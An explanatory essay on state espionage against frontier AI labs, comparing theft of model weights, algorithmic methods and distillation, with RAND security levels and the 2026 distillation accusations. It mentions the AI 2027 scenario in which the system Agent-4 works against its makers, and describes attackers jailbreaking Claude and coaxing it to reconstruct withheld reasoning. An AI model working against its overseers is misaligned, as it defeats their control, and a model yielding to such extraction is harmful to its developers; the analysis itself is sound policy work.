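# Algorithmic secrets and model weights as targets of state espionage in the AI race

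## Models, methods and the idea of a lead

A frontier model is an artificial-intelligence system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build such models, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to spy on them. A spy can steal the finished model, which is a file, or the unpublished methods used to build it. Writers who see AI as a race between the United States and China fear both thefts, but they disagree about which would do more to help China catch up.

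A few people have shaped this debate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the United States should guard its AI work like a military secret. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. It was their best guess at the time, not a recommendation. Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave his view of the race in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He has secrets to protect, so he is not a neutral witness. Security researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have worked out what it would take to stop a thief, but they take no side on which methods a company should share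 or keep secret.

### How a model comes about

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the more recent of two RAND reports on the subject, attributes most of what modern AI can do to three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips. Data is mostly text and computer code. Algorithms are the methods and know-how that determine how much capability a developer gets from the other two.

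A training run combines these inputs. The developer first chooses an architecture, a structure of simple calculations with a vast number of adjustable values called weights, which start out random. The chips then run text through this structure, which predicts each next word, such as "you" after "Pleased to meet". When a prediction is off, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this across text from a large part of the internet. Further training turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Using the finished model is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips apply them to new questions.

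Training is the expensive stage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited a reported 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Amodei said in March 2025 that the industry was approaching training runs costing 10 billion dollars.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file. RAND estimated the size of GPT-4's weights in the terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. To use the file, a thief would also have needed chips for inference and the model's architecture, which an expert might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would not have needed the training data or the 78 million dollars spent on training.

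The file also would not have contained everything OpenAI knew about making it. Weights, code, data and documentation are separate, and a developer can release one without the others, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out in its work on open models. A thief can likewise get one without the others.

### What counts as a method

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and know-how for building or improving models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a wider term, "algorithmic insights", for any novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Some of these insights apply before or during training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data, and general knowledge that anyone can look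 up.

Secrecy of this kind is fairly new. According to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, AI researchers published nearly everything until a couple of years before he wrote, when the leading labs stopped. Amodei has said that a secret worth $100 million may be only a few lines of code, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats to US AI Firms*.

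RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several answers from a model and mark the ones they prefer, and further training then pushes the model towards such answers. RLHF did much to turn text predictors into usable assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what would have happened if a rival had obtained the core of the technique before its inventors described it in public. This would not have given the rival a model to run, but it would have let the rival make every language model it trained from then on much more useful, an advantage that would have carried over from each generation to the next.

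The example is hypothetical, since the inventors published RLHF in 2017 and nobody had to steal it. It also assumes that an early thief would have guessed what the idea was good for. The 2017 paper dealt with video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI's well-known paper on language models that follow instructions came only in 2022. The rival would also need chips, data and engineers to make much use of a stolen method, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves state.

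### Effective compute

Because better methods and more chips both lead to better models, it helps to have one scale for the two. That scale is effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Aschenbrenner gives the standard example in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, a lab that adopts it and keeps all its chips has, in effect, ten times the computation it had before.

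Both factors have grown quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year, while the physical compute behind frontier models grew about fivefold a year. Aschenbrenner also puts the growth in efficiency at about threefold a year. Amodei said that the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. The first two efficiency figures appear to come from the same research, by the institute Epoch AI, so they probably don't confirm each other independently. Aschenbrenner notes that this estimate has wide error bars and misses recent gains that the labs have kept secret.

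The scale also works poorly for methods that mainly bring out abilities a model already has, rather than reduce the compute needed to train it. Aschenbrenner calls such gains "unhobbling" and includes RLHF among them. They can be expressed only roughly as a multiple of compute, and a truly new kind of method may have no equivalent in chips.

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates as a rule of thumb that tenfold more effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation on the human scale. That is roughly the gap between an average exam candidate and one who scores higher than five out of six candidates. The estimate is based partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Redwood gives it large error bars.

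Amodei argues for restricting the sale of advanced chips to China because chips and methods multiply each other's effect. No matter how efficient methods become, he says, whoever spends more on chips still gets the better model, so progress in methods makes each chip more valuable. By the same reasoning, a stolen method is worth more to a country that has more chips.

### Why months matter

A lead is the number of months before a rival has models as capable as the leader's are now. It does not measure either side's resources. In the scenario *AI 2027*, DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months in mid-2026, although all of China holds only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, also forecasts an American lead of about six months until early 2027.

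The following arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from these sources. If efficiency triples and physical compute grows fivefold each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The leader then has about 1.6 times as much effective compute as a rival two months behind, about 4 times as much as one six months behind, 15 times as much as one a year behind, and 225 times as much as one two years behind. On Redwood's rule, a two-month lead would correspond to about a fifth of a standard deviation, which most users would hardly notice, and a one-year lead to a little more than one standard deviation.

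The length of a lead matters because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and each better model speeds up the making of the next. Aschenbrenner expects this to set off an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress that ends in superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human. A country that enters the burst one or two years ahead has room to slow down. It could take an extra six months to research how to keep the new systems under control, to build defences after somebody invents a new weapon of mass destruction, or to give its leaders time to decide. A country that is one or two months ahead can do none of this without losing its lead, and *Situational Awareness* describes this neck-and-neck race as the situation with the greatest risk of self-destruction.

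In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs in September 2027 that the company's newest system, Agent-4, is working against its makers, and they propose to shelve it and return to an older model. The evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and a pause could hand China the lead. By then OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate (again an illustration), a two-month lead would amount to more than eight years of progress at the old pace, whereas in ordinary times it would barely be noticeable. Measuring the lead in months also leaves out how fast each company is moving. In August, DeepCent is two months behind, but AI speeds up its research by a factor of 10 and OpenBrain's by a factor of 25, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

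This argument depends heavily on the burst in AI research. If research speeds up only gradually, a gap of a month or two is an ordinary commercial gap and nothing irreversible happens during it. The argument also assumes that the leader would use a long lead to be cautious, and neither a scenario nor an essay can be evidence for that. Defence officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless, and a government that thinks this way may prefer to use its lead against an opponent rather than to be cautious. The weaker claim that a developer with no lead will fall behind if it waits, whatever its intentions, does seem right.

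### Attackers and security levels

Whether a lab can protect its lead from theft depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 report uses the same definitions. Each class has a security level with the same number, which should stop attacks in that class.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
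|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur, or an untargeted attack | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an opening | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or industrial spies; also an insider, with fewer resources but real access | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
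| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than countries. A leading cyber power can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 operations for the few targets it cares about most. A lab's exposure to China therefore depends partly on how much the Chinese leadership wants what the lab has, and that can change faster than the lab can rebuild its defences. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5, the top security level, than for the lower levels. It describes SL4 as likely to thwart most OC4 operations, but says only that SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations.

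The scale has two versions because a lab may guard its weights better than its methods, or the reverse. Weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) apply to the weights file, and insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) apply to the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it thinks attackers are mainly after its weights. Dean uses a similar scale for methods, called secrets security levels (SSL), with a stricter test that requires a 95 percent chance of holding off an attacker of the matching class.

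Writers who see AI development as a race disagree about how much the theft of methods matters compared with the theft of weights. Aschenbrenner wants labs to secure their methods immediately and their weights by the time AI can do the work of human researchers. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies read OpenBrain's methods for years, and China still decides that it needs the weights. Which theft would end a lead, how hard is each to stop, and what should a lab protect first if it cannot protect everything?

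## Copying a model versus learning how to build one

A thief who takes the weights of a frontier model can run it the next day, which is not possible with its methods alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as immediate, deployable capability, because the thief can use the model, train it further and profit from it without doing any research. They say a method such as RLHF gives a "generative advantage" because it helps with every model the thief builds from then on, on whatever chips and software the thief has. For this reason, they consider certain methods more valuable strategically, in some respects, than any single model.

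A stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers, so its value depends on who holds it. A criminal group could do little with a training recipe except sell it to a better-equipped buyer, and a mid-tier lab could use it to close one gap rather than rebuild a whole system. The value of stolen weights depends less on who holds them, because running a model takes far fewer resources than training one.

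The contrast comes down to two questions. Can the thief use the stolen thing at once, without developing anything? And does it still help two generations later, if the thief gets nothing more from the victim? A pure copy is useful at once but ages. Somebody who stole GPT-4's weights in 2023 would today own a model well behind many that anyone can download for free. A pure lesson is useless on the first day and keeps its value for later models. (A stolen model that can itself do AI research would blur this line, which is a separate argument.)

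### Six properties of a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe methods by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily a method leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief gains from it. They apply these properties only to methods, but the properties fit weights too. The entries below for weights are mostly inferences from how labs store and use weights.

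| Property | Model weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A very large file, up to terabytes | Anything from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access: who needs it for their work? | Few people need the file itself, though many use the model | Sometimes a small team, often engineers and IT staff as well |
| Medium: where is it? | A file that can stay on guarded servers | Code, documents, slides, conversations, people's memories, the weights themselves |
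| Observability: can outsiders detect it? | Outsiders see the model's outputs, not its weights | Some training tricks leave no trace; others are obvious from the product |
| Transferability: does it work elsewhere? | One model, which the thief can adapt | Often works across model families, chips and tasks |
| Shelf life | Until better models are available | Weeks to years |

A secret method can lose its value without being stolen, either because something better replaces it or because a rival finds it independently. A rival searches faster once it knows that there is something to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the details of its method to itself, but everyone could see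 that the idea worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between a method's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. The mechanism lets a model weigh every word in a text against the others. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding is a judgement from discussions with 20 experts, and nobody has measured the correlation across a sample of real secrets. Still, the transformer shows that a lab can't count on size to protect its best ideas.

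### Things that are neither quite a model nor quite a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into making them. Each of their security levels for methods therefore starts from the matching level for weights and adds further measures.

Stolen weights give the thief a copy of the model but only some of the knowledge needed to build one, mostly about its architecture. An expert can work out much of the architecture from the file, including whether the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks. The file does not record which texts the developer trained on or in what order, how it set the pace of learning, or what it tried and abandoned. Thousands of engineers have examined open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they still have to guess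 at much of the training where the developer has not described it separately.

A training codebase, the software with which a lab builds its models, is nearly the reverse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both ideas and their practical implementations as methods, and mention training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines. A thief who has the code still has no model and must pay for the whole training run. But the code spares the thief much of the work of turning an idea into something that runs reliably on thousands of chips, and it contains many small decisions that no one would think to write up in a paper. It transfers less well than the ideas in it, because engineers write it for one company's chips, network and storage, and a thief with different equipment will have to rewrite parts of it.

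The same recipe usually exists in several forms, such as code, an internal document and the memories of the people who wrote both. A spy can therefore copy files, steal the document or draw an engineer into conversation. Because of this overlap, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to match each kind of method with its own protective measure.

Training data is harder to classify, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count new ways of cleaning data as methods but not the data itself. That distinction helps a defender decide what to compartmentalize, but it makes less sense for a thief, who could take the cleaned dataset and benefit from the cleaning without learning how to do it. Like weights, a dataset is a file, but the thief would have to train a model on it before it became useful, and could possibly use it again for the model after that.

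Reinforcement learning environments raise the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment is the task together with the scoring program, such as a piece of broken software and a set of tests that pass once the fault is fixed. A stolen collection of environments can train any model capable enough to attempt the tasks, and it stays useful until models can solve all of them. Thieves can copy both data and environments, as they can a model, but the copies help them build new models, as knowledge of training methods would.

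An engineer hired by a rival can bring useful knowledge without taking any files. Much of what experienced researchers know is about what goes wrong, such as which promising ideas stopped working at large scale or which faults in a training run will correct themselves. DeepSeek's spending gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge can cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the company put the compute for the final training run of its V3 model at 5.6 million dollars, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated its total spending on hardware at well over 500 million dollars. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the hardware also served other projects, but the final run was clearly a small part of the expense. An engineer who remembers the results of the earlier experiments can save a new employer from repeating them.

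Hiring is also legal in most places and on most terms. The law may forbid an engineer to hand over a former employer's trade secrets, but it can't require the engineer to forget what good work looks like. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the unauthorized transfer of methods as theft even when the insider had every right to see them, and they list former employees as a risk with no direct counterpart in protecting weights. Of all these cases, hiring an engineer comes closest to purely learning how to build a model. Engineers can adapt what they know to the new employer's equipment, which a document can't do, but they learn nothing more about the former employer's methods after they leave.

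### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Unlike the cases so far, it does not require taking anything the lab meant to keep inside. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, describes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) how competitors distil models that belong to someone else.

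The competitor starts with its own model, which already handles language, and picks an ability to improve, such as coding. It then needs access to the teacher. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs use proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the service opens another. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with those of ordinary customers to hide them.

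The competitor then sends the teacher tens of thousands of variations on the same kind of request and saves the answers. A single prompt looks harmless. In Anthropic's example, the competitor asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete and transparent reasoning. Finally, the competitor trains its own model, the student, on the saved prompts and answers. The student learns to predict the teacher's words as it earlier learned to predict text from the internet.

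Reasoning is the most useful part of an answer, because it shows the student model how to reach a result, but it is also the part labs are most reluctant to display in full. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek worked around this by giving Claude a completed answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

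Labs can use a model's outputs for more than imitation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude a reward model, the part of reinforcement learning whose scores determine which attempts are reinforced. Labs can also have a teacher model write tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model that imitates answers tends to stay below its teacher on the tasks it copies, but one that practises on tasks and receives scores learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle become better than the teacher that wrote the tasks.

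The student acquires the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of task the prompts covered. Its developer does not get the teacher's weights or training code, or learn how the teacher's makers trained it so efficiently. When a lab distils its own model, it can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher chose, which carries less information. Michael Kratsios, the science and technology adviser to the American president, wrote that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Asia Times. Anthropic says they are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons.

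Distillation also can't replace the main stage of training. If, for illustration, 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens. Developers train frontier models on many trillions of tokens, several hundred times as much. A student model needs that broad training first, and the teacher's answers are then a small, well-chosen addition. A competitor without chips of its own could make little use of those answers, and Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

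Distillation does not require a break-in, because the lab sells the model's answers. A lab could protect its weights and methods at the highest security level and still be open to distillation, as long as strangers could buy access to the model. It can look for suspicious patterns of use and ban accounts, at the risk of annoying honest customers. But a competitor can still buy records of conversations that other people had with the model through legitimate accounts.

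### The accusations of 2026

Three American companies said in February 2026 that they had been targets of distillation. Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the policy publication Lawfare. OpenAI told members of the House China committee in a letter that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil models from OpenAI and other American labs. It also mentioned new and disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026), which quotes the letter. Anthropic published the most detail. On 23 February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

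Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matched data attached to other requests with the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these labs and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it presented the campaigns as a reason to keep those limits.

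The American government joined in on 23 April, when Kratsios wrote in a memorandum to the heads of departments and agencies that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording prompts to get round a model's restrictions. According to Defense One, the memorandum named no companies.

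On 8 September, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, named six companies in a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that, according to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this. If that is accurate, the state tolerated commercial copying, which is a weaker charge than directing it or having its intelligence services carry it out.

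Two days later Anthropic published much larger numbers in a threat report covering activity up to August. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the figures for Alibaba, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives those for Moonshot.

| Company | Date of Anthropic's statement | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Source |
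|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | Internazionale |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026, for May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 | Free Press Journal |

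Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If all 3,500 accounts were active that day, they averaged about 850 exchanges each, which suggests the traffic was automated.

Anthropic alleges that some of these exchanges began as questions from Moonshot's own customers, which Moonshot passed to Claude before presenting the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and trained on the exchanges. DeepSeek and Xiaomi faced similar allegations, and Anthropic accused SenseTime of using Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Relaying is closer to renting a model than to stealing it, because the company can use the model only while its accounts stay open and keeps only the transcripts afterwards.

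The accused Chinese developers and their government have said little about the details. Internazionale reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns to*. China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the allegations as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

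None of this addresses the specific charges about accounts and exchanges. Critics have a better argument that the practice is common. Tom's Hardware repeats a *South China Morning Post* claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, though, so using it is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. Still, the comparison suggests that labs on both sides value other models' outputs.

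### How much did distillation contribute?

The accusers make strong claims about the effect of distillation. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In the advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, is more cautious. In a remark quoted by Just Security, he says that distillation is part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models, but he does not say how large a part.

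No one in this group quantifies the role of distillation in China's AI sector, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't either. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute, because a million repetitive answers may teach a student model less than ten thousand good ones.

There is some evidence from China that developers there have distilled foreign models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a test in which a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaking prompts on several Chinese models and scored how readily each gave signs of a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. Both scored at or near the top of the scale, as did GLM-4-Plus. But a model can also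 pick up such answers from chatbot conversations posted on the web. Even a correct result would show only that some of the teacher model's outputs had got into the training data, not how much they had helped.

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget, and they credit this at least in part to DeepSeek's own algorithmic innovations. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Both accounts can be true. Somebody would have to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs to find out how much each factor contributed, and the only companies that could easily do this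 have no reason to publish the result.

The outputs probably helped. Companies would not run 150 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts if they gained nothing from them, and MiniMax would hardly have switched to a new version of Claude within a day if the old one had worked just as well. The published evidence can't show whether this saved them two months or a year.

### Where distillation fits

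Distillation in effect gives a competitor a poor copy of a model and some help in learning how to build one. The student model imitates one teacher model, only on the tasks the competitor chose to ask about, and becomes outdated as the teacher does. The competitor keeps the saved answers, grades and tasks, which can help train later models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil lets them "lock in gains" (CNAS, 2026). Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI has reported attacks meant to recreate the entire training pipeline. Attackers who try this are seeking to learn how to build a model, although their own engineers would still have to supply the methods.

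Weights are a copy of the model that also gives away part of its design. Code, datasets, environments and an engineer's memory help the new owner learn how to build a model, and they differ mainly in how much work that takes. Those who benefit from them no longer need the victim, whereas a company that relies on distillation has to keep returning to the victim's model. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios made a similar argument in April, when he said he expected the abilities of distilled models to hold up less well as labs get better at detecting distillation.

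Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, appeared in only one of the cases it describes, though that case did involve distillation. If a lab keeps its best model for its own researchers, a competitor can't distill it and would have to steal the weights or the methods.

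## Whether stolen weights erase a lead

The argument that stealing a model's weights would erase the developer's lead has three premises: that the weights are the whole product, so the thief gets what the developer spent its money on; that the thief can run the model; and that the gains from running it last beyond the leader's next model. If the third premise is false, the theft only gives a rival a good model for a while.

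The first premise is largely true of today's models. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, will be a large file on a computer. He asks readers to imagine Nazi Germany with an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb from Los Alamos. The comparison is rough because a thief can copy a model, unlike a bomb, as often as they like, but each copy needs chips to run on.

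The weights file doesn't quite contain everything a thief would need, though. In *AI 2027*, each automated programmer is a program that coordinates the equivalent of about eight copies of a model, and a thief who took only the weights would have to write that program. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain retrains every day, so their copy misses all later updates. A state with good engineers could cope with both problems, so the argument depends mostly on the other two premises.

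### From GPT-4 to an automated researcher

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China. The scenario that perhaps worried him most was a later theft, in which China takes the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. Even if China had been far behind until then, it could immediately use the model for AI research, and any American lead would vanish.

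Both claims can be true because the two models do different work. A lab that runs a stolen GPT-4 can use it to answer questions and write simple programs, but still depends on its own researchers to build its next model. An automated researcher can develop new methods for whoever steals it, using the thief's own training code and some chips. The model proposes a change, writes the code, runs a small experiment, reads the result and tries again, with thousands of copies working day and night. The methods they find suit the thief's chips and software, which stolen methods often would not. A thief who took only the weights can therefore end up with much of the knowledge that went into making the model.

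Rediscovering a method should also be easier than discovering it, since the thief has a finished model to examine. The weights may even contain some of the original methods. Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, is good at AI research partly because OpenBrain has its own large codebases as training data. A model that learned from its maker's code might reproduce parts of it for a thief, though nobody can predict how much.

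Aschenbrenner adds that a theft that only made the two sides' models equal could be enough for China to win, because he thinks China could outbuild the United States in data centres and might be less cautious. This assumes that China can fill those data centres with good chips.

### The theft of Agent-2

The most detailed account of such a theft is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario. In it, the company OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 in early 2026 to speed up its algorithmic research by 50 percent, so a week of research with the model achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The company's executives realise that, while the worst case a year earlier was a leak of methods, China could now increase its research speed by nearly 50 percent if it stole Agent-1's weights.

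By the middle of the year, China's leader has decided to back AI fully. He begins merging China's AI research into one effort led by DeepCent and gathering the country's chips at a guarded site next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese spies already take methods from OpenBrain all the time, but the weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a well-guarded server. Chinese hackers think they can get the file with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model instead of stealing Agent-1 now, at the risk that OpenBrain's defences improve too much in the meantime.

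Waiting makes sense for a thief who has one chance and expects models to become much better at research. A year without a known attempt therefore doesn't prove that a lab's defences work, since an intelligence service that could steal the weights may be saving the attempt for a later model.

In January 2027, Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, while the newest version of Agent-1 could double it. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but at deciding what to study it only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself but demonstrates it to the American government in February. China's leaders recognise its importance and order its theft.

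The attackers get into about 25 servers that run Agent-2 and extract the encryption keys, using the credentials of an insider with administrator rights. The insider may be willing, under pressure or unaware. The attackers take about 4 percent of the file, or 100 gigabytes, from each server, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in network traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring system that runs on Agent-1 detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company, which tells the White House. The president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has cut its main site off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage.

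DeepCent now has to get the model running. It has about half as much compute as OpenBrain, spread across a mix of chips that are weaker on average and hard to connect. Its training software is also slower and fails more often. Fixing this mostly takes effort and testing, which is work Agent-2 does well. Within about a month, the stolen model has helped China use its chips almost as well as the US does.

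By then OpenBrain has a better model. In March it develops Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, so Agent-2 is the best model in the world for only about a month after the theft. The table below gives Dean's estimates for both sides before and after the theft. Research speed is how many times faster AI assistance makes each side's algorithmic progress. The hacking columns show how large a team of top professionals each side's AI could replace on tasks that take such a team one working day. The ratio is calculated by simple division and isn't in Dean's forecast.

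| Date | Research speed, OpenBrain | Research speed, DeepCent | Ratio | Hackers replaced, OpenBrain | Hackers replaced, DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 15 | 15 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 250 | 60 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 100,000 | 5,000 |

Two months after the theft, OpenBrain and DeepCent are level on day-long hacking tasks and nearly level in research. By August, the gap is wider on both measures than it was before the theft, and it keeps growing. OpenBrain has closed many of its fast connections to the outside, which makes a second theft much harder, and DeepCent now has to train its own models.

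In *AI 2027*, the lead shrinks from about six months before the theft to two in August. The stolen weights account for only part of that change, because a Chinese spy inside OpenBrain also passes on methods until August, along with the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The scenario doesn't include a version in which China steals only the weights, so the reader can't tell how much each theft contributed.

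The scenario is therefore less pessimistic than Aschenbrenner about stolen weights, although it rests on most of the same assumptions. The theft of a very good research model shortens a lead but does not end it, partly because Agent-2 is not yet the fully automated researcher he had in mind and partly because China has fewer chips. The numbers are guesses, so they show only what informed people expected in April 2025.

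### How a copy loses its value

Suppose that a thief is nine months behind the leader and that both advance at the same steady pace. The thief steals the leader's newest model but learns nothing from it. On the day of the theft, the two have equally good models. The leader then keeps improving its model while the thief's copy stays the same, so after five months the thief is five months behind. After nine months, the thief's own researchers will have built a model as good as the stolen one, so the stolen copy is no longer useful and the thief is again nine months behind.

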